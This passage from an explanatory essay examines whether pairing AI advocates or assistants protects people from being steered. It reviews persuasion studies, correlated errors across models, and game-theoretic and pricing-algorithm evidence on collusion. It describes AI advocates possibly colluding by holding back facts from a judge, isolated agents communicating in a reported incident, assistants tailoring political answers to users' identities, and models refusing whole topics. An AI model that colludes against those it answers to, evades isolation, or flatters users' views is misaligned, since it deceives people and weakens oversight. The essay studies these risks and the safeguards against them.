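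Wise and colleagues report that some people became more set in their views when a chatbot's message clashed with their politics. They counted 12 such cases among the 35 conservatives who spoke to the chatbot that argued for cuts, and 32 among the 62 liberals who spoke to the one that argued for increases. They found none with the neutral chatbot, and suggest that these backfire effects may be more common than earlier research on factual corrections implied.

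The study's own figures make me doubt that much backfire took place. The 32 liberals had kept the same rating, often the lowest on the scale, while arguing angrily. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who spoke to the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after the chatbot argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation. The ratings mostly show partisans keeping their positions. But people who began at the bottom of the scale couldn't register a stronger view, so the study could have missed some hardening at the extremes.

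Refusing to move is what Mill expected of partisans, and it keeps the steering effect down for a poor reason.

### An AI devil's advocate in a group

People may take criticism more easily when an AI directs it at their group instead of at them individually. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 Koreans in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus the seniors controlled. The groups made decisions such as which employee to promote. In one of each group's two tasks, an AI summarized the emerging consensus about every eight messages and argued against it.

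Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and the juniors gained most. Their sense that they could speak safely rose only slightly, possibly by chance. Lee and colleagues measured how people felt and how hard they had to work, so we don't know whether the groups chose better or whether the AI changed anyone's choice.

### Two AI voices at once

None of these designs gives one person two AI systems that disagree. *Dinner party conversations with an LLM* (Nguyen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, comes closest. Nguyen built two agents with contrasting values. One reasoned as a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and the other as a deontologist, who holds that some actions are wrong whatever the consequences. Eight people discussed polarising topics with the pair and with a single ordinary assistant.

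Participants rated the discussion with two agents more highly, especially on topics they knew little about, though they complained that the agents were robotic and didn't always respond to them. The thesis had eight participants, enough to show that such a system can be built and that people will use it. Nguyen also describes an earlier study with several AI personas, in which users talked most to the one whose opinions made it least likeable, a hopeful sign that people don't always avoid a dissenting assistant.

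In *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), 20 people gave their opinions on contested topics, such as religion and feminism, before and after seeing debates that a language model had held with itself. The researchers wanted to compare people's shifts in opinion with the models' shifts, and left out debates in which the model argued with a built-in bias. No group heard only one side.

Audiences in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) voted before and after debates between two AI systems, which then swapped sides. When both systems argued reasonably well, audiences relied more on what they already believed about the motion than on how either side debated. This could mean that well-matched advocates cancel out each other's influence, or that the audience had stopped listening. Only three people heard each debate, and the study aimed to find the better debating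 system.

Several searches found no experiment that compares people who hear two AI advocates on a question of value with people who hear one advocate or one even-handed assistant, though one may exist.

A second AI can influence people by seeming to agree or disagree with the first. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people talked with an AI persuader while another AI joined them as a fellow listener. They changed their attitudes more when the AI listener was persuaded and less when it resisted. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 18% of people reported changing their opinion somewhat after talking with one agent, 29% after talking with three that shared a view, and 37% after talking with five. Each group had only about 30 people, so the increase is uncertain. But if Nora's second assistant agrees with her first, she will probably be easier to steer than if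 she had used only the first.

### Whether opposing pushes cancel

The persuasive effects of opposing advocates may not simply subtract, because the second advocate is talking to someone whose view the first has already shifted. The earlier estimate that an elite debater could cancel more than half of an AI's persuasive effect assumed that they do.

An invented example shows how adding the two advocates' separate effects could give the wrong result. Suppose each advocate moves a person a fifth of the way from her current position to its own end of a 100-point scale. Someone who starts at 50 moves to 60 after hearing only the advocate for yes, or to 40 after hearing only the advocate for no, so the steering effect is 10 points. If she hears yes and then no, she moves to 60 and then to 48. In the other order, she moves to 40 and then to 52. Whoever chooses the order can still steer her by 2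 points, so the second advocate has removed four fifths of the steering.

If each advocate moves people a fraction r of the remaining distance, the steering effects are

$$\text{one advocate: } 50r \qquad\qquad \text{two in succession: } 50r^2$$

When r is a half, one advocate has an effect of 25 points and two together have an effect of 12.5, so adding the second only halves the effect. In this example, an opponent protects people less when both advocates are more persuasive, which is what Christiano feared. The advocate who speaks last also has an advantage, as Chong and Druckman found for political messages heard days or weeks apart. But the example leaves out rebuttal, which could undo more of an advocate's effect than the formula allows.

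An average can also hide differences between people. In the voter study, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than they moved existing supporters, which would tend to bring the two camps together. In Wise and colleagues' study, partisans mostly kept their views when the message clashed with their politics. If the second pattern holds, two advocates could each persuade only the people who already lean their way. The average steering effect would then be close to zero, but the audience would be more divided.

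Disclosing the advocates' roles also complicates the comparison. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy positions on which chatbots had previously moved people by 10 to 21 points. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence, but a label had only a small effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was also less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In that study, the chatbot was trying to correct misconceptions about economics, so people who discounted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

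Debaters have openly assigned sides, so people may discount both of them before either has answered the other. A debate could then seem to protect people from being steered when most of the benefit came from disclosing the assigned sides, which a single advocate could do more simply. A good experiment would separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of debate by including a single advocate whose role people know.

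The experiment would also have to test steering in both directions under every arrangement. The single assistant and the one that presents both sides would secretly lean towards yes for half the people and towards no for the other half, and the stronger model in the debates would switch sides in the same way. The researchers would compare the steering effects of the three arrangements, then ask everyone again after a month and have them write out the case they rejected. This would take far fewer participants than Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues needed for their study of single advocates.

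### Options that neither advocate defends

Even if two advocates' influence cancelled out, someone would still have chosen what they argue about. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes the question of whether to raise the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. If one AI argued for $7.25 and another for $15, neither would have a reason to mention $11, which a person might prefer.

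Suppose 100 people rank the three wages as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $15 | $11 | $7.25 |
| 35 | $7.25 | $11 | $15 |
| 15 | $11 | $15 | $7.25 |
| 10 | $11 | $7.25 | $15 |

In a debate between a $15 wage and a $7.25 wage, $15 wins by 55 to 45. Against $11, it loses by 40 to 60. The $11 wage would also beat $7.25, by 65 to 35, so a majority prefers it to each of the others. An organiser who wants $15 to win can set it against $7.25, and one who wants it to lose can set it against $11. The share who choose $15 differs by 15 points between the two debates, a steering effect of 7.5 points, even though both debates are fair and nobody changes their mind. This effect is nearly as large as that of the rhetorical devices in the detective stories.

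People do come up with other options themselves. Eight of the 35 conservatives who talked to Wise's chatbot about cutting the defence budget came to support auditing it. A liberal who discussed higher spending with the chatbot decided that there might be "a middle ground" and that the military should first "earn the increase" by showing accountability. The researchers recorded this as a rise of one point, because the scale ran only from less money to more. An experiment that measures only movement between two sides can therefore miss the most thoughtful answers.

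Designers could let each debater propose its own answer, as in the original debate game. In the minimum wage example, a debater trying to win would propose $11, since it beats both alternatives. But the opponent would want to propose $11 too, and the judge would then hear no disagreement. Lee and colleagues' devil's advocate avoids this problem by attacking whatever the group currently favours. It doesn't have to defend a rival option, so it can keep three options open at once, as many as the groups in that experiment had.

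The same problem affects values. Two assistants could argue over whether a dying person's choice matters more than protecting people from pressure, while both assume, without saying so, that Nora has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Better care for dying people might reduce both the suffering and the pressure, but an assistant that leans towards yes or no gains little by mentioning this. The omission may not affect her vote, since the ballot offers only yes and no, but it does affect what she later wants for people in her father's position.

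## Measurements of AI systems: shared errors and collusion

In the minimum wage example, neither advocate proposed $11 because neither would have gained from it. A fact or an option can also be left out because neither AI model thinks of it. Nora's second assistant helps her only if it notices what the first one gets wrong or leaves out. It might fail to do so because the models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way. The models may also collude, meaning that advocates meant to oppose each other act together against the judge's interest. Researchers have measured correlated errors many times by giving different models the same questions. Most of the evidence on collusion comes from economists who study pricing software.

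### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked a wrong answer at random. The paper also compared 349 openly available models on questions that mostly had ten options. Pairs of these models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% by chance.

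Some of this agreement may occur only because certain wrong answers are tempting, just as two students who have never met often fall for the same misconception. But it makes little difference to Nora why her two assistants agree on something false.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. That rate was about 2 percentage points higher if the same company made both, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 open models, many of which build on one another, a shared company or design mattered more than accuracy.

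One pair of models in the first group, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so a user who consulted both would have thought she was getting two independent opinions.

Measuring similarity is harder than it looks, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that corrects for this:

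$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If they actually match on 95%, then k = 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the models always fail together. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

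They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If Nora asked a third AI to settle a disagreement between her assistants, it might favour whichever one it resembles.

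### How many independent opinions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of events whose outcomes were already settled. Newer models have since replaced all three. The 568 questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined a forecast's error as the stated probability minus the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

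The formula for juries whose errors are correlated also gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative. For n models with an average error correlation r, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With three models and r = 0.77, the formula gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Averaging the three forecasts would therefore leave only slightly less random error than asking one model. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the limit, 1/r, that the formula approaches as the number of such models grows. Adding a hundred more models with the same correlation would hardly help.

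However, 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however different their reasoning, because each error would depend only on the outcome. Any two sensible forecasters share some error of this kind, because some uncertainty is unavoidable.

Tests with definite right answers avoid that problem and also cover newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

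Those two figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a second judge helps. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors were independent, it would catch more than 90%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. On a second set of questions, the panel's majority was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

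In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. The formula gives these results:

| Study | Models or judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models as judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
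| Hossain and colleagues, small open models as judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, sentence judgements | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, rough estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The ten small judges were five models, each run separately with two kinds of instructions. They were more independent than the leading models but also far less accurate, scoring 63% on the questions that both groups judged.

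The formula describes how far random errors cancel out, so it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that one group of judges failed together on particular questions. The measured correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

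### Whether the errors reach people

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but also towards what actually happened. Once Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' predictions was small and could easily have been zero.

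This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also much better at forecasting than these models were, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject has more reason to defer.

The same study found that human forecasters working before ChatGPT existed tended to err most on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to be sure, but models would plausibly learn people's mistakes from people's writing. This result may be more worrying for reflection, because if Nora shares a common misconception about how doctors judge whether a patient can consent, both her assistants may make the same mistake and confirm what she already thinks.

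### Whether a different developer helps

Recent measurements give little support to the idea that choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. Among the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' main test, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from another family did not share fewer errors with the judge, although the researchers had expected it to. The two judges with the most similar errors came from different families. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

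One clear exception comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two models that did best across 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. So the errors of strong models aren't always alike, though 62 tasks are few and the pattern may be specific to them.

Differences in ability made models' errors more independent than differences in company did. In Hossain's tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and on these questions a vote among three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven. On a second, harder set of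 questions, the mixed group did best. A weak second assistant may make different mistakes from the first without being a good critic. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than which company made each model. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers using a file-compression program. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. Tieman and Markou corrected for similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often, then tested the models on separate sets of questions with known answers.

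Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar. How much the answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139), so two assistants can give Nora answers that look different and still fail on the same questions. The association between similar texts and shared errors is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

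### What assigned sides can repair

Assigning opposing sides in a debate helps with some shared errors. If both models favour legalising assisted dying, a developer can tell one of them to argue against it, and Nora will hear a case that neither model would have made unprompted.

Models share many opinions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, though they agreed much more on the easy scenarios than on the hard ones. Nine older models in *MillStone* (2025) were nearly unanimous on 26 of 107 controversial issues but often disagreed on the rest. Assigning models to opposing sides would make the most difference on issues like those 26, where they otherwise tend to agree.

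But whoever assigns the sides has to know which position is missing. *Who Owns That?* (2026) asked models and people to settle property disputes by dividing 100 points between the claimants. In one case, the typical human answer gave all 100 points to the person who found the object later. The models split into two groups, with one typically giving that person 40 points and the other 70. A debate between these two positions would have looked like a real disagreement, but neither side would have defended the typical human answer.

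Assigning AI advocates to opposing sides does not reliably fix an omission they share. An advocate looks for facts that help its side, so it may bring up something that an ordinary assistant would leave out. But it has no reason to look for a fact that helps neither side, such as the option of taking a train when both travel assistants are funded by airlines. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how narrow models' initial answers can be. When researchers asked ten models for notable people in a profession or proofs of a theorem, the models kept returning the same few famous names and often the same method of proof, although other valid answers existed. Making the output more random did not solve the problem.

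Models can also refuse to discuss a subject. If all of them refuse, a second assistant is no use to Nora, and a debate can't begin. Shared refusals seem fairly rare at present. In *MillStone*, Claude Opus 4 refused often, but the other models almost never did. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), refusal rates on political requests ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. But averages like these can hide subjects on which refusals are common. For example, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that some assistants answered only a minority of users on abortion. Assigning sides could help if the model refuses only to give its own opinion, but not if the developer has ruled out the whole topic.

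Assigning AI models to opposing sides cannot supply a fact that all of them lack. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek answered the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as which direction people write in. The four models' errors were almost the same in direction and size, probably because the models all learned from the same web, where some scripts get far more attention than others.

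In a debate about one of the neglected scripts, one model would still argue for the right answer. But that model would have no real evidence and might invent some, and the judge could reasonably believe its opponent. A search engine, a library or a person who reads the script would help more than a third model would.

### When the models hear each other

The measurements so far come from models that answered separately, but in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) let models respond to each other. They used 1,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which human commenters disagreed most. In pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each model gave a verdict on who was at fault, read the other's reasons, and could revise its own verdict for up to four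 rounds. The researchers told the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

Depending on the pair, the models agreed on 53% to 66% of the disputes at the start and 83% to 91% by the end. In the disputes where they came to agree, the values they appealed to had also become more alike.

GPT changed its verdict much less often than the models it held discussions with. When GPT and Claude discussed the disputes, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of them and GPT in 3.1%. When GPT and Gemini discussed them, Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% and GPT in only six out of 1,000. These disputes have no answer key, so we can't tell whether GPT had better arguments or was just less responsive to the other model's. Either way, someone who asked GPT and one of the other models to discuss a dispute and report back would mostly have received GPT's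 original opinion, along with the impression that both models had considered it.

Speaking order could reverse this. In another version, the models took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. GPT, which had hardly changed its verdicts when both answered at once, now tended to follow the model that spoke before it.

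All three models have since been replaced, and the researchers ran each discussion only once. Still, the results suggest that advocates without assigned sides may stop opposing each other after a few exchanges. Nora would learn more by getting a separate answer from each assistant before showing either one the other's reply. Assigning sides would also stop the models from agreeing on a verdict, although it couldn't correct errors they shared from the start.

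### How people use several assistants

Model pluralism protects people only if they consult more than one assistant about the same question. Many people have used more than one. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), four in five users had tried a second assistant. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) had used 2.83 platforms on average, but they were unusually interested in technology. In *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of questionnaire respondents used two or more models.

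However, people who try a second assistant don't necessarily rely on it. In the first of these surveys, only about 43% of users deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, such as Claude for programming and ChatGPT for everyday questions. These users still hear from only one assistant on each subject.

Some people check one assistant against another. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants described checking information when its credibility was critical. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked it to find supporting evidence, then had ChatGPT judge whether the result was valid. This could catch an invented source, but he asked Gemini for support rather than objections, and ChatGPT, which gave the original answer, also made the final judgment.

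None of these surveys asked whether people put the same moral or political question to two assistants, or whether they keep the one that agrees with them. Public usage data that would answer either question don't seem to exist. There are a few hints. People in Song and colleagues' experiment trusted a chatbot less when it always disagreed with them. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* said he could spend a whole day "taming Claude to understand my context", but found the idea too annoying. An assistant that already knows a user well has an advantage over a rival that doesn't, even if its advice is no better.

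People may not need to choose an agreeable assistant, because some assistants adjust their answers to the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* varied the political identity that users revealed and rated the answers about abortion on a scale where figures above 5 favour legality. Across these identities, DeepSeek's average ranged from 0.09 to 8.21, Grok's from 0.07 to 4.05, and Mistral's from 6.65 to 8.35. These averages are uncertain because they leave out refusals, which were common.

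If the pattern holds, a strongly conservative user who consulted both DeepSeek and Grok would hear two firm arguments for restriction. Each assistant would be following the same user, so this could happen without the companies planning it or the assistants sharing a bias. Nora could reduce the effect by not telling her second assistant what she thinks, but she would also have to leave out most of what she said about her father.

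### What collusion requires

In collusion, unlike in a shared error, at least one advocate could expose the other but holds back. The debate game of Irving and colleagues is zero-sum, so no deal between the debaters can leave both better off. Collusion requires a goal that both debaters share and the game doesn't score, such as keeping the user in the conversation.

It also usually needs repeated contact. Suppose the companies behind Nora's two assistants both keep intimate conversations for longer than users realise. If neither assistant mentions this, each company earns 10 a month. If one assistant tells users about its rival's records, its company earns 16 that month by attracting the rival's users. The rival then does the same, and each earns 6 a month from then on. Staying quiet pays if

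$$\delta \ge \frac{T-C}{T-P} = \frac{16-10}{16-6} = 0.6$$

Here T is what a company earns in the month it breaks the silence, C is what it earns while both keep quiet, and P is what it earns after the rival retaliates. The factor δ is how much a company values next month's earnings relative to this month's, taking into account the chance that the rivalry continues. Two companies that met only once would expose each other, because δ would be zero. When they expect to compete for years, δ is close to one and the silence can last without any agreement.

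This weakens the protection from Collina and colleagues' theorem, because its proof assumes that the other makers don't react when one becomes honest. In a long rivalry they do react, and fear of that reaction can lead every maker to keep its assistant quiet, even if the makers' goals, averaged together, match the user's.

Two copies of one model may not need repeated contact to collude. If they have the same dispositions and face the same situation, they will probably make the same choice. A copy that would hold back a damaging fact is therefore likely to face an opponent that would do the same, even if the two never communicate. The usual practice of having one model argue both sides does not remove this risk.

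### Pricing algorithms that learned to cooperate

Economists have tested whether independent programs can reach such an understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm's program set prices by trial and error to maximise that firm's profit. The programs could see past prices but had no other way to communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

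After a very long period of learning, the programs consistently charged more than competing firms would. With two firms, they typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The same pattern of retaliation sustains the silence in the example above.

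Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found signs of something similar at German petrol stations. They inferred from changes in pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices, and the models also settled on prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went.

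None of this shows that AI advocates collude, and there are reasons to think collusion would be harder for them than for firms setting prices. All the firms in a market gain from high prices, while two debaters compete for a single verdict. Firms can also easily see a rival's price cut, but an advocate can't easily tell whether its opponent held back an argument or never thought of it, so it doesn't know when to retaliate. But the judge can't tell either, which would make any collusion hard to detect.

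A simple check is to ask each advocate directly about the missing subject. If both assistants can explain how long their companies keep conversations when Nora asks, they didn't leave it out because they lacked the information. That wouldn't prove collusion, since they may have thought the subject irrelevant, but it would show her what to ask about next time.

### Weighing the safeguards

Using models from different developers prevents one company from controlling both sides, and makes two advocates less likely to hold back because they are copies of the same model. It does less against commercial interests that the companies share. The pricing programs in the simulations set prices for separate firms and still coordinated, though less successfully when there were more competitors. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the programs' share of the possible extra profit fell from about 85% with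 two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. A third or fourth assistant might likewise make silence harder to sustain, though only a handful of companies make the leading models.

Separate rewards address the motive to collude. If training rewards an advocate only when its opponent loses, holding back a winning argument reduces its expected reward. But this works only if none of the advocate's other gains depend on both sides, and ordinary assistants have no such arrangement. The companies that make them profit from subscriptions and continued use, whether or not a rival's claim gets refuted.

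Cutting off contact between the advocates would remove their chance to cooperate, but they need to answer each other in a debate. Designers could let them communicate only through statements that the judge also reads, erase their memory between debates, and change the pairings each time. In the example, silence was worthwhile only if δ was at least 0.6. If each advocate had a one-in-ten chance of meeting the same opponent again, and could recognise it, δ would be at most 0.1 and exposing the rival would be the better strategy.

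Erasing an advocate's memory doesn't erase what it learned in training. A model trained through thousands of debates may keep a habit of avoiding certain points, even if it remembers no opponent. Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated during an incident that year.

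Another possibility is to add a third system and reward it for each relevant fact that both advocates left out. It would have a reason to mention the train, the $11 wage or the stored conversations. But it could still miss information that none of the models has, and it might raise trivial points, as the critics in Google DeepMind's training experiment did when they quibbled over wording.

These safeguards are also hard to combine. A company that runs a debate can set the rewards, erase memories and choose the pairings, but it will usually use its own model on both sides. Nora can pick assistants from different companies at home, but she can't change what either company rewards its assistant for.
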